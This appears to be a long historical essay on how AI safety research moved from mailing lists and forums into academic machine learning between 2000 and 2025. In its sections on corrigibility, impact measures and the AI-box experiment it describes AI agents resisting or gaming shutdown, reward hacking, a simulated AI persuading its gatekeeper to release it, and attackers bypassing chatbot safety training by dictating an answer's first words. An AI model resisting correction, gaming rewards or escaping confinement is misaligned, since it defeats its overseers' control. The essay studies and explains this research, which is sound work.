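# How AI safety research moved from online forums towards academic machine learning, 2000–2025

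## How safety research worked on mailing lists and forums

AI safety is research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, chiefly from highly capable systems that pursue the wrong goals, that people misuse, or that escape human control. Alignment is the part concerned with getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. The three main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted a total of 9 papers on AI safety in 2019 and 744 in 2025. People had been writing about the subject for almost twenty years before that rise began, much of the time on a mailing list, a few blogs and some small forums. How much of the rise came from their work moving into academia, rather than from a separate academic literature growing up beside it, depends partly on what they were doing and how they judged each other's work.

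Forum research is research that an author first publishes as a post on a mailing list, blog or forum, where readers judge it through comments and votes. A preprint is a paper that its authors put online before peer review, or without it. In peer review, specialists chosen by an editor or conference committee read the paper and advise on whether to accept it. Machine learning researchers value conferences above journals, and they value main-conference papers most. These papers have passed peer review and appear in the conference's proceedings. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to a conference, with their own organisers and lighter review, and their papers usually do not count as proceedings.

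### From SL4 to LessWrong

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, started the earliest of these venues. In 1999 he announced a mailing list for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring about smarter-than-human intelligence. He wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that membership was for people with "time, brains, influence, or money". The SL4 list followed within about a year. Its name stood for "Shock Level Four", the top of Yudkowsky's scale for how far a future technology goes beyond what people take for granted. One early member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from an older futurist list, the Extropians, and mainly discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Members argued over whether such a system would be dangerous by default.

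Issa Rice, who compiled the *Timeline of the rationality community*, traced the first message on the SL4 mailing list to 6 February 2000. That March, Greg A, the chief executive of a technology company, was discussing automated secretaries there. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the start of the list too late, at around 2001.

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence came out of the same circle. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, their stated purpose was to "create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013 and now argues for halting the development of superhuman AI, which it originally set out to build. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023), Burden and colleagues describe a later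 shift in focus to the dangers but could not establish when it happened.

Yudkowsky moderated SL4. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, a message inviting outsiders to the list's first live chat, he described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, and said it usually favored advanced topics over rehashing the basics. But former members remembered a good deal of repetition. According to LessWrong's account, Yudkowsky grew frustrated with the reasoning of the people he was arguing with, tried to teach them Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability based on evidence), gave up and went largely quiet. He then decided that he would have to teach people to think more clearly before he could find capable safety researchers.

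That project produced Overcoming Bias, a group blog on human rationality that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began in November 2006. An early snapshot of the site, which Rice transcribed, lists 21 contributors, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In February 2009 Yudkowsky started a new site, LessWrong, with his own posts from the blog, and in March its administrators opened posting to anyone who registered. Activity peaked between 2011 and 2013, at more than 15,000 page views a day, then fell as the main writers left for their own blogs or offline work. Ruben Bloom recalls in *A Brief History of LessWrong* (2019) that some users had declared the site dead before a team under Oliver Habryka took it over in 2017 and rebuilt it.

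### Comments in place of referees

The development of Friendly AI illustrates how the channel worked. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001. Burden and colleagues paraphrase his definition of a Friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity and benevolent. Its main goal would be to become friendlier, and it would use experience to correct its understanding of what friendliness requires. This left open whose values the system should start from. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as an answer. Under this proposal, the AI should work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and act on it where different people's extrapolated wishes agree.

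SL4 members were criticising the proposal in detail by that autumn. On 1 October 2004 Michael Wilson, in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, answered at least eight people in a single message. He objected mainly to the phrase "fully informed". He argued that some questions are too complex for a person to understand, so something more intelligent has to form an opinion for them, based on their preferences. The process might then destroy something the person values, in a way that the original person cannot recognise and the improved version does not report. Wilson suggested that the AI running the process act as a neutral party and watch for such losses, though he conceded that this made it harder to keep the simulated people's knowledge that they are simulated from affecting the result. He also doubted that the programmers could leave the whole calculation as a black box, as Yudkowsky wanted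 on ethical grounds, because they would need trial runs that would show them possible futures.

This serious criticism reached Yudkowsky within months. A referee might have raised the same points, but Wilson volunteered his, and no editor required Yudkowsky to answer them. They appeared between a dispute about consciousness and some jokes about tentacle monsters. Nearly two decades later, Burden and colleagues were still asking how much people must agree before the scheme can count their wishes as coherent. They read the scheme as a design philosophy more than a blueprint, which is probably the most charitable reading.

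The message also shows how quickly the members developed a shared vocabulary. In 2003 Bostrom published a thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because its only goal is to make more of them. By October 2004 Wilson could write "paperclip optimiser" without explanation, alongside "UFAI" for an unfriendly AI and "Sysop" for a superintelligence that polices everyone else. This shorthand let regular readers discuss ideas quickly, but an AI researcher who came across the archive would have understood very little of it. From March 2009 LessWrong had a wiki where newcomers could look up such terms. In 2014 Bostrom gathered many of the ideas into a book, *Superintelligence*, that a general reader could follow.

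Overcoming Bias allowed longer and more orderly argument. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a series of posts whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, while Hanson expected growth to be spread across a whole economy, quite possibly one of simulated human brains. MIRI later collected the exchange in a book, which includes posts by other writers who joined partway. Carl Shulman wrote about the brain simulations, and James Miller added a post called "Billion Dollar Bots". Readers got both sides in full within weeks, from people who knew the question well, which no journal of the time would have managed.

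Experiments were harder for others to examine. Three times between 2002 and 2005, Yudkowsky played the part of an AI locked in a box and tried to persuade another person, using only typed conversation, to let it out. The *Timeline of AI safety* records that he succeeded each time, but the players kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could examine how he did it.

LessWrong added a voting system modeled on Reddit's. Readers voted posts and comments up or down, and authors accumulated a score called karma. The site advised newcomers to treat repeated downvotes on one topic as a sign of a mistake in reasoning, not of mere disagreement. But voters didn't have to give reasons or show that they could follow the argument. Voting was also open to abuse. Administrators banned one user in July 2014 for downvoting other people in bulk, and the same person apparently came back under a new name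 that December. Two years later, Rice notes, the site switched off downvoting for a time.

Most people who posted and commented were unpaid. The institute supported Yudkowsky with money from private donors, at first the Atkinses and later mainly the investor Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to a donor survey that Rice quotes, four of those who gave more than $3,000 in 2013 had first come across the institute through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. Later funding was larger and came more from institutions. By July 2022, according to figures on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, LessWrong and its parent organisation had received grants of over $2.3 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn gives, $2 million from the Future Fund and $760,000 from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Authors with this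 kind of backing did not need a publication record to keep their jobs, and most of the people who decided whether to keep funding them were not specialists in AI.

### The quarrel over academic standing

One prospective funder, Holden Karnofsky, did examine the institute closely. He had co-founded GiveWell, which assesses charities for donors, and in May 2012 he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)" on LessWrong. Karnofsky thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent, which acts in the world, and a tool, such as a route planner, which calculates and displays options but leaves the choice to a person. He also questioned the institute's credibility, because he would have expected more impressive people to have endorsed its claims by then if they were as important as it believed and it argued them well.

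Yudkowsky welcomed the post. In a comment that Rice preserves, he ranked it beside the debate with Hanson as "the second attempt to mount informed criticism of SIAI". He meant this as a compliment, but it also suggested that people had properly examined the institute's ideas only twice in the twelve years since he founded it. In a longer reply, Yudkowsky argued that a tool that searches through plans for the world still needs a standard for which plans are good enough to display, so the problem of specifying human values remains. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, answered the organisational complaints, accepted many of them and listed what had changed.

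The institute had tried to publish some academic work by then. Yudkowsky had written a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 Oxford University Press book, and presented a paper at a small conference on artificial general intelligence in 2011. More papers followed after the institute changed its name to MIRI, several of them at workshops of AAAI, the main American association for AI research. The best known is "Corrigibility", which Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong presented at a 2015 AAAI workshop on AI and ethics. A corrigible system lets its overseers correct it or switch it off.

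The paper's problem can be illustrated with a little arithmetic. A system that maximises expected utility picks whichever action has the highest average score. Suppose such a system has an off switch, and continuing its task is worth 5 points on average.

- If shutdown is worth 2, the system gains 3 points by keeping people away from the switch.
- If shutdown is worth 8, it gains by alarming people until they press it.
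- If shutdown is worth exactly 5, the system looks indifferent. But it can now take a gamble that pays 10 or 0 with equal odds, see how it turns out, and get itself switched off whenever it loses. That yields 10 half the time and 5 the other half, an average of 7.5.

The numbers are only an illustration, but the three cases follow the summary by Burden and colleagues, who conclude from the result that no simple choice of score makes the system safe to correct. The result assumes that an advanced AI would maximise expected utility. Burden and colleagues point out that people are generally intelligent without doing so, and they leave open whether AI systems would be different.

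"Corrigibility" restated a worry from the forums in a form that academics could check. It still appeared at a workshop, and the wider research programme behind it did not convince Open Philanthropy's reviewers. In 2016 the funder, which had grown out of GiveWell and was then led by Karnofsky, gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed", in the words of the grant write-up that Rice cites.

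### The Alignment Forum

MIRI had meanwhile opened a narrower venue, the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, for mathematical work on idealised reasoning agents. The *Timeline of AI safety* dates its launch to 2014, while the EA Forum's entry on its successor, the AI Alignment Forum, gives about 2015. The AI Alignment Forum entered public testing on 10 July 2018 and launched on 29 October. The LessWrong team built it as a meeting place for the 50 to 100 people they believed were working on alignment at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and universities.

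At the launch, the forum's founders wrote that twenty years earlier they might have put their effort into a journal or a conference, but that a forum could offer faster and more comprehensive peer review. In the 2021 version of the forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the team listed the advantages as immediate publication, easy linking, and "distributed rating of quality", which they equated with peer review. They also described the field as pre-paradigmatic, meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on methods or on what a good result looks like. That is a fair argument for accepting unfinished work. When the team asked 34 people invited to the test version how often they wanted to see different kinds of content, informal discussion of research methods and background assumptions scored 4.1 out of 5, almost level with new machine learning research at 4.2.

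Members of the Alignment Forum could post without review and could promote other people's posts from LessWrong. A newcomer was supposed to write good alignment posts on LessWrong, have members promote them, and wait until several members were enthusiastic enough for an invitation. According to the FAQ, working on alignment professionally was not sufficient, "even if you are doing really great work". From August 2021, outsiders could also submit posts directly and expect a decision within a few days, compared with months for a conference. In the forum's first three years or so, several hundred researchers contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

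These rules kept the standard of discussion high, but authors and judges came from the same small set of organisations. Specialists in statistics or control theory who might have spotted errors had little reason to be there, and some users thought the arrangement would put them off. One predicted that researchers elsewhere would react badly if they heard that people had to go through a website about rationality to join a safety forum. People also disagreed about whether forum authors owed it to the field to publish in academic venues as well.

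A group of researchers has since announced plans for the kind of journal the founders had passed over, with paid reviewers who sign their reviews. *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement, describes it as a venue for foundational work that the "current publication ecosystem underserves". A reader commented to ask whether it would take very speculative philosophy, conceding that such work would be especially hard to review. The organisers replied that they were still discussing the question.

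## How the problems were restated for machine learning, 2015–2020

A machine learning researcher in 2014 who shared the forums' worries could do little about them at work. Researchers in the field train a system to score well on an objective, a formula that measures success, and publish results that others can check. Forum writers mostly discussed superintelligent systems, which nobody could train or test, and very few employers paid anyone to study the subject. Before it could become ordinary research, someone had to express it in terms of objectives and training, find experiments that researchers could run on existing systems, and pay them to do so. The funding came before the restated problems and the experiments.

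### A conference, a letter and $7 million

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that Jaan Tallinn helped to found in 2014, invited forum writers and leading AI researchers to a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. It kept the press out, and nobody could share a talk without the speaker's permission. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Yudkowsky and Shane Legg, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, on a panel about whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction, and Hanson on the panel about AI's effects on the economy.

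That month the institute also published a very mildly worded open letter. The signatories asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention superintelligence or extinction. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, and the list in the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) includes Yudkowsky and Soares as well as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in neural networks. The letter made the subject respectable, though it was too general to show that they agreed about the danger.

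The research agenda attached to the letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), divided the technical work into verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security and control. It illustrated validity with a robot vacuum cleaner rewarded for the amount of dirt it picks up. If the robot can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. The example came from the standard AI textbook, which Russell had co-written, so academics already knew that a badly chosen objective could backfire.

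Elon Musk, who had spoken at the conference, gave the institute $10 million for grants. By 1 July it had chosen 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants and planned to award them about $7 million, as Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of this after concluding that Musk's $6 million for the round would leave good proposals unfunded. Grants went to both Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Tom Dietterich, the president of AAAI, his for work on systems that detect when a situation is new to them. Other projects dealt with economics and autonomous weapons.

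Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) described the institute's grant round as the first explicitly meant to fund mainstream academic work on AI safety. It also acknowledged that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out after the institute told finalists that requests under $100,000 stood a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this might partly explain why deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was under-represented. This was a serious gap because AI was advancing fastest in deep learning.

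### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Dario Amodei was one of the advisers who reviewed the applications for Open Philanthropy. The following June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed problems for deep learning researchers to work on. Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané were at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at UC Berkeley. Christiano and Steinhardt had both been in Puerto Rico, and one of the institute's grants supported Christiano.

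"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended harm caused by a badly built or trained system. It sorted accidents by where the design fails and illustrated each kind with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

| Where the design fails | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way to clean |
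| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision, if its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| The objective is too costly to check often | Scalable oversight | Throw out a stray phone with the sweet wrappers, because nobody can check every item |
| The system behaves badly while learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out ways to mop |
| The system behaves badly while learning | Distributional shift | Use methods it learned in an office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous |

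Distributional shift occurs when a system is used in situations that differ from those in its training. It fits the last category loosely, since the harm comes after training has ended.

Amodei and colleagues described practical problems with current methods, which they expected to matter more as systems became more capable, rather than arguing from superintelligence. They wrote that accidents can be discussed without such extreme scenarios, and that invoking them can lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". A reader could therefore accept every problem on the list while rejecting Yudkowsky's views. They also proposed experiments for each problem. To study oversight, for example, a researcher could let a system see its score in only 10% of practice runs and measure how much more slowly it learned.

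Only some of the five problems came from the forums. Amodei and colleagues credited a LessWrong post with an informal version of the side-effects problem, and their discussion of oversight drew heavily on a blog essay by Christiano. But they described safe exploration as arguably the most studied of the five, and statisticians and econometricians had worked on distributional shift for decades. The term "AI safety" now covered both kinds of work, so a later paper on distributional shift could count as safety research even if it didn't draw on anything from the forums.

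### From "low impact" to a penalty

Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote "Corrigibility", wrote the LessWrong post. In *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012), he imagined an AI whose existence makes little difference to the world beyond a small task, such as making a thousand paperclips. To measure the difference, a designer would compare a forecast in which the AI is switched on with one in which a chance event erases it first. Armstrong suggested comparing them on a huge number of indicators, from each country's GDP to the price of circus tickets, and asked whether readers knew of mathematical tools that would make this rigorous. One reader replied that such an AI might use nanotechnology on a massive scale to force the world back onto the path it would have taken without the AI. This reader thought that a large penalty on changing the world would lead to an AI that exerts a great deal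 of power.

Amodei and colleagues started from a cruder version that a programmer could write in an afternoon. In reinforcement learning, a system (the agent) receives a number called a reward as it acts, and it learns to collect as much reward as possible over time. To discourage side effects, the designer can subtract a penalty:

total reward = task reward − λ × d(sᵢ, s₀)

Here s₀ is the initial state of the world, sᵢ is its current state, d is some measure of the distance between them, and λ sets how heavily that distance counts. If the robot breaks a vase, d increases and the robot loses reward at every later step.

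The distance d also goes up when someone else changes something, so the agent has a reason to resist all change, whoever causes it. Suppose a colleague puts a coffee cup on a desk that was empty at the start, which adds 2 to d. With λ at 1, the robot loses 2 points per step for as long as the cup stays there. It can earn more by taking the cup away, and more still by keeping the colleague out of the room.

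A better approach is to compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had followed a passive policy, such as standing still. The cup is on the desk in both cases, so it adds nothing to the penalty, but the broken vase still does. Standing still isn't always passive, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may do more damage than one that keeps going. The result also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan counts as constant change if the description records the position of each blade, but as no change if it records only that the fan is on.

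In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli pointed out another fault. Suppose a robot earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt that would otherwise destroy it. In the comparison world, where the robot never acted, the vase is destroyed, so after collecting the reward the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. They proposed restarting the comparison at every step and measuring only the difference between taking the next action and doing nothing now. Once the robot has rescued the vase, leaving it alone incurs no penalty.

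### Turner's two audiences

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, had also changed what the penalty measures. He first presented the idea, attainable utility preservation (AUP), on the Alignment Forum in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018). Under AUP, an action has a large impact if it greatly changes how well the agent could pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of extra goals, which can be random, and computes

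penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a in state s and then did its best, and ∅ means doing nothing. If an action lowers one of these values from 8 to 3 and raises another from 5 to 9, the penalty is 5 + 4 = 9. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to pursue almost any goal.

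Forum readers gave the proposal a demanding review that dealt with an agent of unlimited ability, the case they cared about. One objected that a term in the main proof had no clear definition. Another wondered whether an agent under such a penalty could do anything useful. A third described a device the agent might build to hide the impact of a slow plan to seize control. Turner later revised parts of the formalism.

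In the forum post, Turner had considered every computable goal and announced a "closed-form solution to low impact". In the 2019 paper, he and his co-authors instead discussed a robot in a factory and tested AUP in small grid worlds, where an agent has to reach a square without, for instance, irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. They normally used 30 random goals, but found that five were enough to protect the crate. Turner then presented the paper to forum readers in *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation*.

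The simple version of AUP failed in one of the grid worlds, where the agent shuts down unless it disables an off switch within two steps. The agent disabled the switch. In Turner and colleagues' worked example, the only extra goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step, with each later point worth 0.4% less than the one before. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling it is therefore 1 point, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250. To fix this, Turner and colleagues proposed having the agent look several steps ahead before making the comparison.

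Wainwright and Eckersley released a harder test, *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to the number of living neighbours. Small disturbances in the game can spread a long way. A reader of Armstrong's post had suggested a very similar test in 2012, running the Game of Life with and without the AI and comparing the results.

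Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks, along with a penalty on distance from the starting state much like d(sᵢ, s₀). They measured side effects as disturbance to green cells, which the agent's reward ignored. In the three tasks where nothing moved by itself, the distance penalty did well on side effects, beating AUP in two of them, although it earned less reward. The fourth task, in which new cells kept appearing at random, tested the argument made in 2016. The agent with the distance penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward, while AUP earned 111% as much reward as an agent with no penalty and caused 39% as many side effects.

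AUP did less well on other tasks. It removed only a quarter of the side effects in one and somewhat reduced the agent's reward in another. When the researchers set the penalty too high, the agent stopped moving. Still, NeurIPS gave the paper a spotlight presentation, according to Turner's website, TurnTrout.

### An academic home

The institute's grants lasted at most three years, shorter than most doctorates. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. The funder openly intended the centre to help build a field. It expected the centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and consider a career in it, to let people already working on safety give it more time, and, as a well-funded centre at a major university, to "solidify the place of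 this work" within machine learning. It also knew of no mainstream academic of comparable seniority who focused more on the risks of advanced AI than Russell.

When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that within two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. The grant provided only about $1.1 million a year, so the centre would need other funding to reach that level of spending. In 2021 the funder renewed its support with $11,955,246 over another five years for research and student training (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, 2021). The renewal shows that the funder was satisfied, but an outside assessment would be stronger evidence of how well the centre had done.

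CHAI is best known for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share an objective that only the person knows, and the robot has to infer it from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a Berkeley doctoral student who also worked with Turner, developed the off-switch game with Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel to apply this idea to shutdown. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits and leaves the switch within reach, the person will allow the good action and stop the bad one, for an average of 5. Uncertainty therefore gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone, which earlier work on the corrigible agent had struggled to provide through a fixed reward for shutdown. The advantage disappears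 if the robot becomes certain of the objective, and it shrinks if the person makes mistakes.

Amodei and colleagues had already cited both ideas in June 2016, two months before the grant, so Open Philanthropy was expanding an existing group. The grant mostly paid for research time and students. Rohin Shah, for instance, earned a doctorate at Berkeley and later worked on safety at DeepMind.

Companies also funded this research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and co-authors from OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper on learning from human preferences, which directly addressed the oversight problem. People watched pairs of short video clips of an agent and picked the one they preferred. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. With human feedback on less than 1% of their behavior, agents learned to play Atari games, and a simulated robot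 learned to do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written an objective. Turner and colleagues cite the paper for a familiar failure, in which an agent exploited the learned reward by hitting a Pong ball back and forth indefinitely. Companies later used the same basic method to train chatbots, which made it the most influential of these restatements.

### What the restatement left out

Critics attacked the new list from opposite directions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), a workshop paper apparently written around 2020, compared three of the five problems with real cases. In two of these cases, a safety mechanism existed but people failed to use it. The death of a woman hit by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018 looks like a failure of safe exploration. The car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, and the operator was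 looking at a phone. But Uber's managers had a way to monitor operators and rarely used it, and the official investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck in 2016, the driver could have taken over but was relying too heavily on the system.

Raji and Dobbe's example of side effects was Netflix, which released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations and was sued over privacy. They argue that a company may knowingly accept harm to others, a possibility that a theory of accidents excludes. Amodei and colleagues could fairly reply that they had called privacy, fairness and misuse urgent but set them aside as separate problems. Raji and Dobbe also chose only one or two cases per problem, which don't show how often the categories fail. Their third example supports the list to some extent. A cancer centre in Texas spent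 $62 million on an IBM system that learned from guidelines and journal articles because it could not get patient records. This is very close to what Amodei and colleagues meant by relying on a substitute that is easier to obtain than the true objective. The car crashes are harder to answer, because the drivers were not watching the road and better exploration algorithms would not have changed that.

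Forum researchers worried that the tractable versions left out the hardest part, a system clever enough to find strategies its designers never thought of. An agent in SafeLife can destroy a few cells, but it can't build a second agent to do its work, a strategy one of Turner's readers had imagined. Good results there are therefore only weak evidence that the penalty would hold against such a system. Some researchers on the forums, including one who recommended a grant for Turner anyway, thought impact measures were very unlikely to make much progress on the core of alignment. Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference and had designed a rival measure, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful impact measure probably has to draw on human values. If she's right, the restated problem still depends on the one Yudkowsky had been trying to solve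 in 2004.

The best defence of small experiments is that they can reveal the kind of mistake that would matter later. In the off-switch experiment, the agent got around the penalty in a way that its designers could describe exactly and then try to prevent. But researchers also have to guess which systems will matter. Turner wrote in October 2024 that he had expected AI to develop through robots and reinforcement learning, and that a robot running on a language model was unlikely to break a vase by taking an instruction too literally. He concluded that his low-impact work "has not yet mattered for AGI", though he thought it might one day help to control agents built on language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has since taken up AUP again, with the same sum of absolute differences at its centre.

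## How machine learning conferences came to accept safety research

A safety paper could get into a main conference if reviewers liked it as ordinary machine learning. NIPS, since renamed NeurIPS, accepted Hadfield-Menell's paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in 2016 and Turner's SafeLife experiments in 2020. Conferences were slower to recognise safety as a subject of its own, and some ways of doing so required much more commitment than others. A workshop needs little more than willing organisers and a room. A subject area is a label that authors choose on the submission form, which helps the conference find reviewers who know the topic. A track is a separate stream of the main conference with its own call for papers, and often its own reviewers or criteria.

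| Form | Date | Conference | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | June 2016 | ICML | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild (again at NIPS 2016 and ICML 2017) |
| Workshop | December 2017 | NIPS | Aligned Artificial Intelligence |
| Workshop | January 2019 | AAAI | SafeAI |
| Workshop | May 2019 | ICLR | Safe Machine Learning (SafeML) |
| Workshop | December 2022 | NeurIPS | ML Safety |
| Workshop | July 2024 | ICML | Next Generation of AI Safety |
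| Subject area | 2025 | ICLR | Alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations |
| Track | 2023 | AAAI | Safe and Robust AI |
| Track | 2025 | AAAI | AI Alignment |

### Workshops, labels and tracks

The earliest workshop series began the month "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out, and one of that paper's co-authors helped to run it. In the call for papers (*CfP*), Steinhardt (2016) asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or come from an attacker, giving self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. For the December edition, the organisers also asked, in NeurIPS's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, how to deploy autonomous systems safely at a scale where people can no longer monitor them.

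Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) co-sponsored that edition of the workshop. In *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, CSER explained that such workshops embed safety in the wider field and give authors somewhere to publish. The centre counted 29 papers "in AI safety", a generous description given that the workshop also invited specialists in security and causal inference. Still, the Future of Life Institute noted that this workshop covered long-term problems, while two other events at the conference covered only near-term ones.

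The following year, the word "aligned" appeared in the title of a NeurIPS workshop, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. Its organisers, who included Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell and David Krueger, introduced the problem without mentioning superintelligence. They compared AI systems with people, who also cause trouble when their incentives are wrong.

SafeAI brought in safety engineers. The call for papers on EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* page listed corrigibility, reward hacking and the safety of AGI alongside cars, robotics and certification, and one of the organisers worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. The 2022 papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, include a comparison of two kinds of image-recognition network for safety-critical systems and a survey of safety concerns in computer vision, which would have been of little interest to readers of the Alignment Forum.

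The SafeML workshop at ICLR gives the clearest measure of the balance between near-term and long-term safety research. Victoria Krakovna co-organised it partly to bring researchers from the two areas together, and about 100 people came. *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) records that only 5 of the 35 accepted papers dealt with long-term safety or value alignment, while 14 were about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail.

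Two of the five came fairly directly from MIRI's circle. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate there, presented an algorithm that avoids irreversible mistakes by handing some decisions to an adviser. The other paper, by Ryan Carey, tested quantilisation, an idea from a MIRI researcher in which an agent picks at random from the better actions a person might plausibly take instead of searching for the best one. In altered video games where the visible score differed from the true one, quantilising agents earned more true reward than agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or plain imitation. Forum ideas reached the conferences by this route, but in 2019 they made up a small part of the safety research presented there.

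By 2024 AI safety was familiar enough for workshop organisers to concentrate on products. The ICML (2024) workshop in Vienna on the next generation of AI safety invited work on content moderation, synthetic data and training methods. Alignment researchers were now attending the conference and also holding their own meeting alongside it. Five days before the ICML workshop, 129 people met in Vienna for the *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024), where the speakers included Stuart Russell and Jan Leike.

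The labels on the submission form changed after the workshops did. ICLR's *Call For Papers* for 2023 put safety under "societal considerations", together with fairness, privacy and interpretability. The 2025 call had a similar entry. Neither call named alignment, but the 2025 submission form did, in the label shown in the table. The submission with the highest average score that year, 9.5 out of 10, carried that label. In it, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a chatbot's answer, so an attacker who can dictate those words can often get the rest of a harmful answer.

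The label covers much besides alignment, including papers on biased lending decisions, but it probably improved the reviewing. Starting with its 2025 conference, ICLR required most submissions to have at least one author serve as a reviewer, so more safety submissions should also have meant more reviewers who knew the subject. The rules also let authors submit work they had already posted online or presented at a workshop, so an idea could start on a forum, become a preprint, get comments at a workshop and end up in the proceedings.

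AAAI opened a track for safe and robust AI in 2023 and one for alignment in 2025. The second track gave alignment its own call for papers at a large general AI conference, ten years after the paper "Corrigibility" appeared at an AAAI workshop.

### Why the work grew after 2021

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) revised the research agenda for large models. Two of its four authors, Steinhardt and John Schulman, had also co-written "Concrete Problems". The paper divided the work into robustness (withstanding hazards), monitoring (identifying them), alignment (steering systems) and external safety (reducing hazards in how people deploy systems), and described all four as ready for research. Because robustness now counted as safety research alongside alignment, a specialist in adversarial examples could work on safety without changing subject.

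Dan Hendrycks, the lead author, co-founded the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco in 2022. That year's NeurIPS workshop used almost the same four headings. Its organisers wrote in *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) that they believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss existential risk explicitly. They offered $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for authors who explained how their work related to that risk. The prizes suggest that the organisers did not expect researchers to make the connection unprompted.

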